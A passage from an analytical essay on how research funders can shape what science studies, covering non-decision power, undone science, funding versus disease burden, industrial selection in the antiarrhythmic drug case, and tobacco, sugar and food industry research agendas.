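Nelson Polsby, an ally of Dahl's, pointed out that for everything that happens, an infinite number of other things do not, so an investigator has to decide which of those matter. If residents wanted something and openly pursued it, Dahl's method had a reasonable chance of detecting it. If they did not, an investigator who studied the matter anyway was substituting an outsider's idea of what mattered for theirs, and was likely to prejudice the result.

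Raymond Wolfinger added that when a theory predicts that people will protest if left alone, and they do not, their silence could mean either that somebody's power has stopped them or that the theory is wrong. Dahl had made a similar complaint in 1958. If a city's visible leaders turned out not to be a ruling elite, people who believed in one could always say that a hidden group stood behind them, and another behind that.

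Critics of research funders can easily end up with a theory that no evidence could count against. Someone convinced that industry controls a field can read every missing study as suppression and every hostile study as one that industry tolerates for show.

Some silences also have an innocent explanation, which *Power and Luck* (Lukes and Haglund, 2005) sets out in order to dispute. The political theorist Brian Barry defined luck as the probability of getting what you want without trying. Keith Dowding added that some groups are systematically lucky because of how society is arranged, while others fail to defend their interests because they find it hard to organise. He warned against assuming that whenever people are powerless, someone powerful must be stopping them. A packaging company could be lucky in this sense because millions of shoppers each have only a small stake in research on contaminants,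 so none of them has much reason to organise a campaign for it.

Lukes and Haglund reply that powerful groups often make it harder for others to organise, and that chance is a poor explanation when the same people keep getting what they want. This is a good reason to investigate groups that seem lucky, but it does not show that they have power. Dowding offers a more useful test of whether a group has power or is only lucky, which is to see whether it can respond when somebody challenges its interests.

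### The standard of evidence for a non-decision

Lukes rightly answers Polsby that an exercise of power may be real even if it is hard to prove. But anyone who alleges one still needs evidence, and the debate produced three ways to provide it.

One way to detect power that keeps an issue from being raised is to compare similar places, as Crenson did, and see whether the issue arose where the suspected power was weaker. Another, which Bachrach and Baratz favoured, is to look for grievances that people expressed privately or gave up on early. This largely meets Polsby's objection, because the people affected have named the issue themselves. A third is to specify how the power might have worked and look for evidence of it, such as a person who remembers dropping a proposal and can say whose reaction they feared.

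A claim about a non-decision is convincing when all three kinds of evidence agree and the innocent explanations fit the facts less well. A comparison alone justifies suspicion but not a conclusion, and silence alone justifies neither. Crenson's case is good but incomplete by this standard. It has a comparison, frustrated campaigners and a plausible mechanism, but it does not rule out that people in Gary put jobs ahead of clean air.

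Research is harder to judge than air pollution in that hardly anyone doubts that people prefer clean air, but there is no similar agreement about how much research a topic deserves. Woodhouse and colleagues, who want scholars to study neglected topics, concede that nobody can prove what the right balance is. Critics therefore do better to show that a funder's stake changed the agenda than to argue that the agenda is wrong.

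### A veto, a missing call and a dull topic

If the packaging company's contract gave it a veto, and the company used it to stop an article on contaminants in recycled plastic, Dahl's test would be enough to identify the company's power, because the two sides wanted different things and the company won. The paperwork would be good evidence. The charge of suppression would fail if the records showed that the team had withdrawn the article because its measurements were faulty, or that the article had come out despite the company's objection. A sponsor that has never vetoed anything may still do harm, because researchers, like the officials at the Foreign Office, may have avoided writing whatever would have provoked it.

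Suppose the company pays for recycling research for ten years and never issues a call for proposals on contaminants. To show that this is a non-decision, a critic would first need to find someone who wanted the call, perhaps a toxicologist who suggested it to the company or a chemist with a dated draft proposal. The critic could show how the call was blocked with minutes recording that managers struck the topic from a list because it might hurt sales. The critic could also compare many funders with larger and smaller stakes in plastic, or the same company before and after it sold its plastics business.

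The case against the company would be weaker if funders with nothing to lose had ignored contaminants just as often, or if the company had also passed over many topics that could not have hurt it. The strongest evidence in its favour would be a record of funding contaminant research when somebody proposed it. But comparisons can also mislead in the company's favour because, as Lukes notes, two causes may each be sufficient to produce the same result. If a ministry would have kept the topic off the agenda for its own reasons, a different decision by the company would have made no difference, but both would have contributed to the neglect.

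If a chemist never submits an idea, the company may not know it exists, so this is a separate question. Notes or emails from the time are better evidence than later recollections. It would also help to know whether chemists who do not need the company's money pursue the same idea. If they drop it too, the idea may be poor.

Finally, imagine that packaging companies pay for most doctoral places in the field for twenty years, nearly all of them on sorting plastics. The students become professors and reviewers, and they sincerely find contaminants dull. Lukes had this kind of power in mind, and it is the hardest to demonstrate because nobody has a grievance, a rejected proposal or a memory of being afraid. The best evidence would come from students who began with similar interests and ended up with different funders more or less by chance. If only the company-funded students lost interest in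 contaminants, the funding probably shaped their taste. The theory would be less plausible if both groups lost interest equally, or if chemists in countries without such funding found the topic just as dull.

Lukes would also look at what people do when the pressure lifts. For example, he takes the mass conversions of Untouchables in India to religions that preached equality as evidence that power had produced their acceptance of caste. The equivalent in research would be a new, independent source of money for work on contaminants. But a rush of applications would be ambiguous, because new money attracts researchers anyway. It would be stronger evidence if researchers kept working on contaminants after the new money ran out.

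## Undone science: research that goes unfunded

It is easier to investigate why nobody has studied a question if somebody has asked for the study. Sociologists of science look for such requests in disputes between campaigners and industry, and call the missing work undone science. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) defines it as research that goes unfunded, remains incomplete or gets little attention, but that social movements or other civil society groups often think worth doing.

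David Hess, in *Undone Science* (2016), describes the absence of this research as systematic. Frickel and colleagues say it happens because elites set the priorities of both public and private funders, and research is too expensive for most other people to pay for. They call this only a tendency, because elites disagree with each other, funders differ, and some projects need no outside money.

Undone science is a gap in research that somebody has noticed but nobody has filled. Hess classes it as a known unknown in *Undone science and social movements* (2015). If a consumer group asked for tests for residues in recycled plastic and nobody would fund them, the tests would be undone science. If the tests had been done and the packaging company vetoed an article about them, that would be suppression, because the results would exist. If nobody had thought to look for a contaminant, that would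 be ordinary ignorance.

The definition gives campaigners a lot of authority. In *Undone Science and Smart Cities*, a study of opposition to wireless electricity meters, Hess describes people who find little research "that could have been used to support their concerns". But nobody can know before a study whether it will support those concerns. A request for research shows that people want an answer, but showing that the question deserves the money takes a separate argument.

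### Chlorine, refinery air and breast cancer

Frickel and colleagues bring together four studies, each by a different member of the team. Jeff Howard studied a dispute around the Great Lakes, where chemical plants had left toxic chlorinated pollutants. In the early 1990s Greenpeace and the International Joint Commission, which advises the American and Canadian governments, proposed that industry give up most major uses of chlorine and that chemists systematically develop alternatives. They also argued that testing compounds one at a time could never identify all the harmful ones, because there were tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of industrial substances, by-products and breakdown products. Howard calls research on that scale undoable.

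Regulators hindered the search for substitutes for chlorine products because they restricted a chemical only on detailed evidence against that chemical. The industry supported this approach. It had spent decades developing chlorine products and saw no reason to replace them. Brad Lienhart of the Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry group, said that a product's effects on the environment depend on its own physical and chemical characteristics. This is a reasonable objection to banning a whole class of chemicals, but it doesn't justify failing to look for substitutes.

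The commission and Greenpeace stopped promoting their proposal in the mid-1990s. A treaty signed in 2001 required countries to phase out twelve chlorinated pollutants, but it targeted each on its own record. As of 2010, thousands of less studied compounds remained unregulated, and the systematic search for alternatives had still not been done. The case also shows that a call for more research can backfire, because people who demand more tests of individual chemicals implicitly accept a system that the campaigners believe can never catch up.

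Gwen Ottinger volunteered with two environmental groups, in California and Louisiana, that were helping people living beside refineries and chemical plants. The residents suspected that emissions were making them ill, but there was little research they could use to find out. From the mid-1990s they collected their own samples with cheap devices called buckets, which capture air over a few minutes, such as when a plant is flaring off gas. Regulators sampled for 24 hours every sixth day to get a broad picture of air quality.

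Activists had the bucket samples analysed by a federally approved method, which gave the buckets some official credibility. But Louisiana's legal limits applied to averages over eight hours or a year. When activists announced that a sample taken near a refinery in 2001 contained 29 times the legal limit of benzene, they were comparing a few minutes of air with one of these averages. Jim Hazlett of the state's environmental agency said a similar claim was not true.

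Hazlett was right about the comparison, but that doesn't show the air was safe. If a ten-minute spike reached 29 times an eight-hour limit and the air was otherwise clean, the eight-hour average would be only about 60 percent of the limit. The plant would comply with the law, and nobody would have learned whether such spikes make people ill. In Norco, Louisiana, residents' samples prompted Shell Chemical to start an extensive monitoring programme in 2002, but it too measured long-term averages, and the research on spikes remained undone.

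Local monitoring became public policy in California. Ottinger (2026), in *Repairing Relations With Science*, describes a July 2017 law that requires regulators to set up community-level monitoring in heavily polluted neighbourhoods and to plan emission cuts in the worst affected. At a 2018 workshop, San Francisco Bay Area regulators acknowledged that these neighbourhoods had gained less than others from cleaner air, and praised community leaders who already worked with them on monitoring. This is the clearest success among these cases, though Ottinger does not attribute the law to the buckets.

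Even so, the new measurements did not settle the original question. Ottinger reports that air samples sometimes contained too little pollution to detect, that data from monitors at the plants' fences were sometimes unreliable, and that firm links to residents' illnesses were usually hard to establish. Brian Butler, an organiser for the environmental group Greenaction, told the workshop that the effort would fail unless it quickly reduced people's exposure, and said, "We know where the places are." On this view, regulators can call for more research to postpone acting on what they know.

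For the breast cancer study, Sahra Gibbon spent several years studying a British research charity and interviewed more than 45 of its fundraisers, advocates, scientists and staff. A marginal group of activists wanted research on environmental causes of the disease, which was missing even though no industry opposed it. Most of the women involved in the charity raised money for genetic research and thought it inappropriate to tell scientists what to study. One said laypeople could not contribute much to that decision. Environmental causes were still a marginal topic in 2010, although geneticists were becoming interested in how genes and environment interact.

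Patients and campaigners may disagree about what research is missing. They can also prevent research, as Joanna Kempner found in the fourth study, a set of interviews about "forbidden knowledge".

### Why the work goes undone

Some research goes undone because nobody can make money from the answer. *Randomised trials in context* cites Every-Palmer and Howick on the lack of trials of exercise as a treatment for depression, despite some evidence that it works about as well as drugs. They point out that nobody can patent exercise. A drug company need not fear the result to ignore exercise, since it would have nothing to sell either way. The packaging company has a stronger motive to avoid research on contaminants, because a bad result could cost it sales. According to *From invited to uninvited participation (and back?)*, medical researchers had long neglected rare diseases until patient associations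 drew medical, political and public attention to them.

Regulatory standards are a different obstacle because they define what counts as data. Louisiana's standards relied on averages, which made the residents' samples irrelevant to most official purposes, no matter who paid for them. Companies may defend a standard that suits them, as the chlorine industry did, but an official can apply it without having a stake in the answer.

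Lack of access to data often involves the interests of whoever holds the data. Meta, for example, would not let researchers request the content that teenagers saw. Frickel and colleagues also mention trade secrets and classified research. Secrecy can have legitimate reasons, such as users' privacy or national security, so a refusal alone does not reveal the motive.

Fashion within a discipline can leave a question unstudied even when no funder would mind the answer. Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, suggest that researchers favour drug trials partly because they are easier to design and interpret than trials of physical or psychological therapies. Some questions never occur to researchers. Stephen Holgate, who chaired a British network of lung researchers, said that breathing exercises for asthma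 would never have become a popular topic if patients and researchers had not met to set priorities. After they met, a randomised trial of the exercises won funding.

Career incentives can reinforce fashions in research. Yegros-Yegros, van de Klippe and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring why global health needs are unmet by research efforts*, found that researchers in middle-income countries such as China and India get more citations for work on diseases that mainly burden rich countries. This may draw them away from illnesses that are more common at home. But researchers who studied diseases of poorer countries were no less likely to publish in prestigious journals, so the incentive may be weaker than the citations suggest.

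A funder's stake in the answer is therefore one of several possible reasons that research goes unfunded. It is most plausible where the funder could lose money or controls the data.

### Neglected compared with what?

Polsby's objection that an infinite number of things do not happen also applies to research. Every grant leaves countless other studies undone, and most of them do not deserve funding. A critic who calls a topic neglected needs a baseline for how much research it should get.

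In medicine, the usual baseline is disease burden. Researchers measure it in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), which count the years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal* (Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to help match 8.6 million papers from 1999 to 2021 with the global burden of 16 groups of diseases. Cancer's share of the research was larger than its share of the burden, and the reverse was true of heart and circulatory disease.

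The overall mismatch halved between 1999 and 2019, mainly because infectious diseases became less of a burden, while the mix of research hardly changed. When Schmallenbach and colleagues recalculated the mismatch as if that mix had stayed fixed after 1999, they got almost the same decline. Research did shift quickly in an emergency, though. Respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the group that includes COVID-19, rose from 3 percent of disease research in 2019 to between 12 and 14 percent in the next two years.

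People who agree that funding should be judged against disease burden can still disagree about whether a condition is underfunded. Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues (2011), in *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease*, compared what the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) spent on 29 conditions in 2006 with what several statistical models predicted. The table gives the difference in millions of dollars, with a minus sign where the NIH spent less than predicted.

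| Condition | Burden alone | Burden and charity income | Funding proportional to burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | +2,474 | +2,306 | +1,835 |
| Perinatal conditions | +297 | +114 | −194 |
| Dementia | +18 | −159 | −524 |
| Asthma | −198 | −235 | +40 |
| Depression | −719 | −689 | −951 |

In the first model, the expected amount is what the NIH typically spent on a condition with that burden, so the agency's own spending pattern is the norm. Under that pattern, a condition with twice the burden got only about 37 percent more money. The second model also accounts for how much charities raised for each disease. In the third, expected funding rises in proportion to burden, after adjusting for hospital admissions and their average cost. Depression looks underfunded and AIDS overfunded in every model, so those findings are fairly robust. Whether the other three conditions look underfunded or overfunded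 depends on the model.

In *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease burdens*, Carter and Gevorkian (2024) compared 26 conditions, leaving out HIV/AIDS because it distorted the results. In 2019, none of their five measures of burden accounted for more than about 5 percent of the variation in funding. They attribute this to inertia in research programmes and to political decisions, especially a large increase for Alzheimer's disease in 2016, when dementia's share of the burden had not changed. They doubt that burden justified the increase. But under the proportional model of Gillum and colleagues, dementia was underfunded by more than $500 million in 2006, so at least part of the increase could have been a correction.

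A heavy burden of disease does not always call for more research. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues point out that some complications of pregnancy already have medical solutions that many women cannot get. According to *Exploring static and dynamic relationships between burden of disease and research funding*, the NIH considers scientific opportunity and the balance of its portfolio as well as burden. A more serious problem for critics of funders is that burden statistics can link illness only to causes that somebody has studied. The residents of Norco cannot use them to judge whether benzene spikes deserve more research, because measuring the harm from the spikes would require that research.

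Research can also be compared with what affected people say they want. Crowe and colleagues compared the priorities of 14 British partnerships of patients, carers and clinicians, each concerned with a condition such as asthma or stroke, with trials recruiting in Britain. In their corrected figures, drugs made up 18 percent of the treatments in the priorities, 37 percent of those in non-commercial trials and 86 percent of those in commercial trials. Exercise, psychological therapy, education, social care and similar approaches made up 59, 32 and 3 percent of the same three groups. So research could match disease burden perfectly and still neglect the treatments that patients ask about.

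The partnerships chose only their top questions, and the trial registry may have missed studies of non-drug treatments that used methods other than trials. Stated priorities also depend on who is asked. Gibbon's fundraisers would probably have given a different list from the activists worried about the environment.

Critics who suspect a particular funder need a third baseline, which is what funders without its stake choose to support. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues found that diseases with a heavier burden in rich countries, such as breast cancer, had ten times as many papers per DALY as diseases that occur almost entirely in poorer countries, such as malaria. The papers that 23 large drug companies wrote or funded had much the same pattern as all the others, most of which came from public research organisations. Malaria is neglected relative to its burden, but the companies' choice of diseases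 is no worse than that of public funders.

That may understate the companies' influence. Yegros-Yegros and colleagues think it plausible that companies shape public research priorities, partly by paying for work in public laboratories. If they do, public research is not an independent baseline for judging company research. But rich countries' governments also have their own reasons to study their citizens' diseases, and the similarity between public and company priorities is consistent with both explanations.

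Commercial interest shows much more clearly in which treatments get tested than in which diseases get studied. Drugs were more than twice as common in commercial trials as in non-commercial ones, and Schmallenbach and colleagues found that industry involvement was associated with a worse match between research and disease burden only in late-stage clinical trials. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the focus on drugs, though, because drugs were also twice as common in non-commercial trials as in the priorities of patients and clinicians.

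## How selective funding can mislead a field without changing any result

Funders choose among researchers as well as topics, and researchers who study the same question often disagree about how to answer it. A company can pay people whose methods already tend to give answers it likes, and then leave them alone. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (2017), the philosophers of science Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner call this industrial selection and argue that it can bias a whole field even if no researcher changes a method, a finding or an opinion to please the company.

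### A hundred chemists and two methods

Suppose 100 chemists each do one study to test whether recycled plastic releases harmful amounts of contaminants into food. Fifty use method A, which leaves the plastic in warm oil for ten days and finds harm in 60 percent of studies. The other fifty use method B, which leaves it in cold water for an hour and finds harm in 20 percent. Both methods are defensible, because packaging holds oily food as well as cold drinks. In total, 40 of the 100 studies find harm.

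A packaging company then pays every user of method B for two more studies. The field now produces 50 studies with method A and 150 with method B, and 60 of the 200, or 30 percent, find harm. Later all the chemists retire, and universities fill the hundred posts in proportion to each method's output. Method B produced three-quarters of the studies, so its users get 75 of the posts. If the company keeps paying each method B user for two extra studies, the share that finds harm falls to 24 percent, and after another round of hiring to about 21 percent.

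| Stage | Users of A | Users of B | Studies | Studies finding harm | Share of all studies | Share of unsponsored studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the company pays | 50 | 50 | 100 | 40 | 40% | 40% |
| Company pays users of B | 50 | 50 | 200 | 60 | 30% | 40% |
| After one round of hiring | 25 | 75 | 250 | 60 | 24% | 30% |
| After two rounds of hiring | 10 | 90 | 280 | 60 | 21% | 24% |

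The company's funding raises the number of studies that find harm from 40 to 60 and the number that find no harm from 60 to 220. Nobody altered a study, but anyone who judges by the balance of the literature will think recycled plastic is much safer than it seemed before.

Ending the funding would not restore the original balance. If the company withdrew after the second round of hiring, ten users of method A and ninety of method B would do one study each, and 24 percent of the studies would find harm. Hiring by output would then preserve that mix of methods.

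Whether this misleads anyone depends on which method is better. If the oil test greatly exaggerates what happens in a kitchen, the company's money has made the literature more accurate. A shift towards the sponsor's preferred answer therefore does not by itself show that the field has been misled.

### What each safeguard would do for the chemists

Even if a contract gave the chemists complete control of their data and an unconditional right to publish, every number in the table would stay the same, because the company does not want to suppress any of these studies.

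A firewall that only kept the company out of the design and analysis would also change nothing, because researchers who use method B would do so without the company's influence. A stricter firewall, like the one at the Health Effects Institute, would stop the company from picking the teams. If an independent panel split the extra hundred studies evenly between the methods, the share finding harm would stay at 40 percent. But the company could still get much the same result by asking for research on bottled water, for which the cold-water test is the obvious choice.

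Disclosure works well at first. If readers set aside the sponsored studies, 40 percent of the rest still show harm. After the first round of hiring, however, the unsponsored studies are skewed too, and only 30 percent of them show harm. A young chemist who got a job because the company's grants had made method B so productive may never have taken the company's money, and so would have nothing to disclose.

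Registration does not help either, because the chemists can name their method in advance and follow it exactly. Holman and Bruner make a similar point about Douglas and colleagues' 2014 guidance on industry funding, which recommends freedom to publish, protection for whistle-blowers, varied sources of funding and independent oversight. Holman and Bruner don't object to these measures but argue that a field could comply perfectly and still be open to industrial selection.

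### Drugs for irregular heartbeat

Their historical case concerns drugs that suppress arrhythmias, or irregular heartbeats. In 1979 the Harvard cardiologist Bernard Lown proposed that suppressing certain extra beats might prevent sudden death. He also warned that the drugs could make arrhythmias worse and that the vast majority of patients needed no treatment. Cardiologists around Harvard therefore treated only high-risk patients and judged the drugs by whether patients died.

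Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle were more enthusiastic. They measured whether a drug reduced the extra beats. This was a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome patients care about. Researchers could get a result in days or weeks, while a study of survival took years and cost far more.

Drug companies sought out researchers like Morganroth and Winkle. They arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) should evaluate the drugs, where one speaker called measuring cardiac deaths "unreasonably expensive". When Winkle identified potentially deadly side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled their contracts with him. Researchers whose views suited the companies kept their funding, published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on FDA panels. During the 1980s the surrogate became the field's default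 measure, even among researchers without industry money. Morganroth had advocated the same methods before he worked with industry, so his views did not come from its funding.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, began in 1987. Investigators gave a drug or a placebo to heart attack survivors whose extra heartbeats the drugs could suppress. In April 1989 they stopped testing two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reported the final count. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the two drugs had died (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). According to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*, a follow-up trial of a third drug also ended early because of excess deaths. Earlier studies had correctly found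 that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but that effect was a badly misleading guide to survival.

In *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, Maloney (1989) cited the manufacturers' estimate that more than 200,000 Americans were taking encainide or flecainide when the news broke. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that antiarrhythmic drugs caused tens, if not hundreds, of thousands of deaths. At the trial's excess death rate, 200,000 users would have just under 10,000 extra deaths in ten months, though many of them had different conditions from the trial's patients. An estimate in the hundreds of thousands is therefore hard to accept unless it covers older drugs and many more years.

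The case is also less purely one of selective funding than Holman and Bruner suggest. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* (Leefmann 2021) summarises a fuller account by Holman alone. In that account, Morganroth repeatedly blocked critical discussion at the conference, and companies had the same study published in several journals and sometimes hindered the publication of contrary evidence. Publication clauses and journal rules can address some of this conduct.

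The philosopher Jeremy Howick draws a different lesson from the case, that doctors should not trust a plausible mechanism when they could run a randomised trial. This explains why the surrogate was dangerous, and Holman's account offers one reason cardiologists adopted it. Another reason is that the surrogate was cheap, which would have appealed to researchers and regulators even if companies had funded everyone equally. Industrial selection probably contributed, though nobody can tell from this one case how much.

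### Holman and Bruner's simulation

Holman and Bruner respond to the possible objection that funding must have swayed the cardiologists unconsciously with a computer simulation of 20 researchers whom money cannot sway. The simulated researchers choose between giving patients a drug and withholding it. Withholding is better, with a success rate of 50 percent against 45 percent for the drug, but the researchers do not know this.

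Each researcher starts with random beliefs about the two options, a productivity of 50 to 100 trials per round, and a method. Holman and Bruner represent the method as personal success rates drawn at random around the true ones. For example, one researcher's way of counting successes might give the drug a success rate of 52 percent, and another's 41 percent. The variance of these draws measures how much methods differ across the field.

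In each round, the researchers test whichever option they think is better. They then revise their beliefs based on their own results and those of the colleagues they are in contact with, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. They take all results at face value.

Each round also has a 2 percent chance that a researcher leaves. The replacement starts with random beliefs but copies the method of one of the remaining researchers, as a student might copy a supervisor. The probability of copying researcher *k* is *k*'s number of trials divided by the total for that group, so someone who runs 150 trials is twice as likely to pass on their method as someone who runs 75.

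Finally, a company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method overstates the drug's success rate by more than a set margin. With a margin of three percentage points, it funds everyone whose method puts the success rate above 48 percent. The money gives recipients more results to share and a better chance of training the next newcomer, but it doesn't change anyone's beliefs or methods.

Even without the company, the researchers settle on the better option less often as their methods become more varied, because some methods make the drug look better than it is. Company funding lowers their success further, and 100 extra trials per round lower it more than 20 do. If everyone uses the same method, the funding has no effect because the company has no methods to choose between. The company here exploits the same variety of methods that philosophers of science often recommend as protection against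 bias.

### Passing on only the convenient studies

A company can also mislead people with research it did not fund. In 1954 the American tobacco industry's research committee sent a pamphlet emphasising favourable studies to nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers. Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner (2018), in *How to Beat Science and Influence People*, built a simulation to test whether this tactic could work even if all the studies were honest.

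Their scientists compare a familiar option that works half the time with a new one that works slightly more often, say 55 percent of the time. Policymakers begin sceptical of the new option, do no research themselves and hear from some of the scientists. A propagandist sees every result and shows the policymakers only those that make the new option look worse.

Small studies give the propagandist many misleading results to choose from. If scientists try the new option ten times per study, about 26 percent of studies will show fewer than five successes by chance. With a thousand tries per study, fewer than one study in a thousand will show fewer than 500 successes. In many of the simulations with small studies, the scientists became more than 99 percent sure of the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers did better when they consulted more scientists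 or when the difference between the options was larger. Adding scientists to the field did not generally help policymakers who consulted the same number as before, because it also gave the propagandist more flukes to choose from.

Weatherall and colleagues also simulated a propagandist who runs new studies and hides the unwelcome ones, a practice that publication rights and registration are meant to prevent. Selectively sharing other people's results was often more effective, as well as cheaper and less risky. Contracts, firewalls and author disclosures don't apply to this sharing because the company has no part in the research.

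However, the policymakers in this simulation treat the propagandist's selection as a fair sample, whereas a real official might discount a bundle of studies from a tobacco company. Weatherall and colleagues suggest that policymakers could adjust for this, but they did not simulate it. The simulated policymakers also count a study twice if they hear about it from both a scientist and the propagandist. When the researchers removed this double counting, the propagandist had less influence, but the overall pattern was similar.

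Industrial selection and selective sharing reinforce each other. In the plastics example, the company's grants and two rounds of hiring more than triple the number of studies that find no harm, and the company could send any of them to a regulator.

### True findings about other causes

The tobacco committee also promoted the work of Wilhelm Hueper, who showed convincingly that asbestos causes lung cancer. The finding was correct and important, and it helped cigarette makers by giving people something else to blame for the disease. O'Connor and Freeborn (2025) analyse this tactic in *Industrial Distraction*, with Coca-Cola's funding of research on exercise as their main modern example.

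They use probabilities to show how selective funding can mislead even a perfectly rational person. Suppose someone thinks it 60 percent likely that sugary drinks lead to obesity and 40 percent likely that inactivity does. On learning that obesity has risen, the person should raise both figures, to about 77 and 52 percent. If research then establishes that inactivity leads to obesity, the figure for sugary drinks should drop to about 63 percent, because inactivity already explains some of the rise, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

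O'Connor and Freeborn argue that this is harmful even though the person has learned something true about inactivity and reasoned correctly. The company chooses what people hear about, so they get too much evidence on inactivity and too little on drinks. The calculation assumes that there are only two possible causes and that they are independent. The effect matters most when people know little about the product. If good trials had already shown that sugary drinks cause weight gain, learning about inactivity would be no reason to doubt it.

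There is some evidence that such messages affect real people. SPECTRUM (2022), a public health research group, described an experiment in which researchers showed participants actual industry statements about alternative causes of harm and found that such arguments create uncertainty about a product's risks.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues see the same tactic in technology research. Facebook argued in a study it produced that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation, and Google, Facebook and Twitter funded or facilitated research on labels that discourage users from sharing misinformation. Users' choices matter and are worth studying, but outsiders, who lack the companies' data, find it hard to balance this work with research on the platforms' design.

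### Changing the assumptions

The models show that these mechanisms can mislead a field, but not how often they do. Holman and Bruner chose the size of their field and the gap between the options for illustration, and the figures for the chemists are invented. The size of the effect also depends heavily on the amount of money. If the packaging company had paid for ten extra studies instead of a hundred, the share finding harm would have dropped only from 40 to 38 percent before any hiring.

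Holman and Bruner's company also knows in advance how each researcher's method will perform. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, considered this unrealistic and suspected that it produced the result. In their simulation of 100 scientists, the company starts without this knowledge and learns from the results of the scientists it funds. They were surprised to find that the company could still prevent agreement on the truth and, when methods varied widely, could lead the field to the opposite view. This answers the objection about advance knowledge, but only funded scientists do research in this simulation. A company that is the sole funder therefore decides who works at all, which gives it more power than most real companies have.

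Rival funders can reduce the bias or add to it. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funds the most productive researchers. When the agency counted company-funded trials towards productivity, it also funded the researchers the company favoured, and the field became less accurate. When it ignored those trials, accuracy improved substantially.

In the chemists' case, suppose a public agency pays for another hundred studies on top of those the company has sponsored. If it funds only users of method B, because they publish more, the share of studies finding harm falls from 30 to 27 percent. If it divides the new studies equally between the methods, the share rises to 33 percent, and if it funds only users of method A, the share returns to 40 percent. Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto found that a funder who chose scientists at random also weakened the company's influence,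 though in some runs the field still failed to agree on the truth. They doubt that an agency could reliably identify and ignore company-funded work, because researchers' disclosures are patchy.

The damage in the example lasts because universities treat the number of studies as a sign of merit when they hire. If they ignored output and kept the posts evenly split between methods, the share of studies finding harm would stay at 30 percent while the company was paying and return to 40 percent when it stopped.

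None of these simulations includes anyone who checks whether a method is sound. Replication would expose many of the flukes that Weatherall and colleagues' propagandist relies on, but it would not by itself correct industrial selection, because a chemist who repeats a cold-water study in cold water should get the same answer. Reporting the two methods separately would help more, since method A would still find harm in about 60 percent of studies however many method B studies the company had paid for. Somebody would have to measure contaminants in the food people eat to settle which method to trust.

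Philosophers disagree about how reliably science makes such corrections. Romero (2016), in *Can the Behavioral Sciences Self-correct?*, found in simulations that repeating experiments and pooling the results leads to the right estimate only when the scientific community is organised in certain ways. Bruner and Holman (2018), in *Self-Correction in Science*, reply that correction is possible if researchers are committed to seeking the truth and developing better methods of inference. The heart drugs partly support both views. Cardiologists who had taken industry money helped lead CAST and exposed the error, but by then flecainide had been on the market for four years, and a public institute had to pay for a trial that counted deaths.

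## Who chose the questions in medical and nutrition research

In a simulation, the programmer decides that the company pays for convenient research. To learn what real companies do, researchers have counted the topics that companies fund, read their internal documents and interviewed scientists. Alice Fabbri, Lisa Bero and others at the University of Sydney reviewed this work in 2018. They searched all fields for studies of how industry influences the questions researchers ask, and found 36 after excluding those that dealt only with methods or results.

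Nineteen of these studies analysed research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour questions about things they can sell. Makers of drugs and devices fund research on drugs and devices. Food companies tend to fund research on single nutrients rather than whole diets, because they can add a nutrient to a product and advertise it. These counts can show that companies' choices follow their markets, but not what the same researchers would have studied with other funding.

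Another seven studies used internal documents from the tobacco, alcohol, sugar and mining industries. The documents showed companies promoting research agendas that supported their policy positions and protected them from lawsuits, and spreading those agendas through conferences, committees and joint projects with outsiders. Such documents can reveal a motive, which a count cannot, but they are often available only for companies that have faced lawsuits.

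The remaining ten studies asked researchers about their experiences. Industry funding was associated with a shift towards applied work that had commercial uses. The researchers disagreed about whether companies should help to set research agendas, and those who accepted industry money tended to approve. They may have taken the money because they already approved, or come to approve after taking it.

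### What internal papers reveal

Five tobacco companies funded the Center for Indoor Air Research. In the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Bero describes an analysis of the centre's projects. None of its peer-reviewed research focused on second-hand smoke. It covered subjects such as carpet fumes and whether an office plant improves the air, which Bero calls "distracting research". The centre also paid for a much smaller set of projects that did focus on second-hand smoke, but these bypassed peer review and ended up in court cases. A lack of interest among the sponsors therefore cannot explain why the centre's published research did not focus on second-hand smoke.

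In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, a trade body, commissioned Harvard scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The review appeared in *The New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without disclosing the foundation's money, and it blamed fat and cholesterol and played down sugar. Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz studied the foundation's records and found that it had set the review's objective and seen drafts, so it was involved in the answer as well as the question. But many scientists with no ties to the sugar industry also blamed fat at the time, so the records are better evidence of what the foundation wanted than of how much difference it made.

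### Exercise, nutrients and processed food

Most food companies have not had to open their archives, so researchers have had to infer the companies' priorities from publications. Fabbri, Chartres and colleagues (2017) classified 213 randomised trials of nutrition interventions for obesity in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda*. Two-thirds of the trials with food-industry sponsors tested changes in specific nutrients, but nutrients were also the most common subject overall. In 44.2 percent of all the trials, investigators changed the nutrients in a diet that also cut calories, while only two trials tested a whole dietary pattern. Hardly any funder, public or private, paid attention to how heavily processed the food was.

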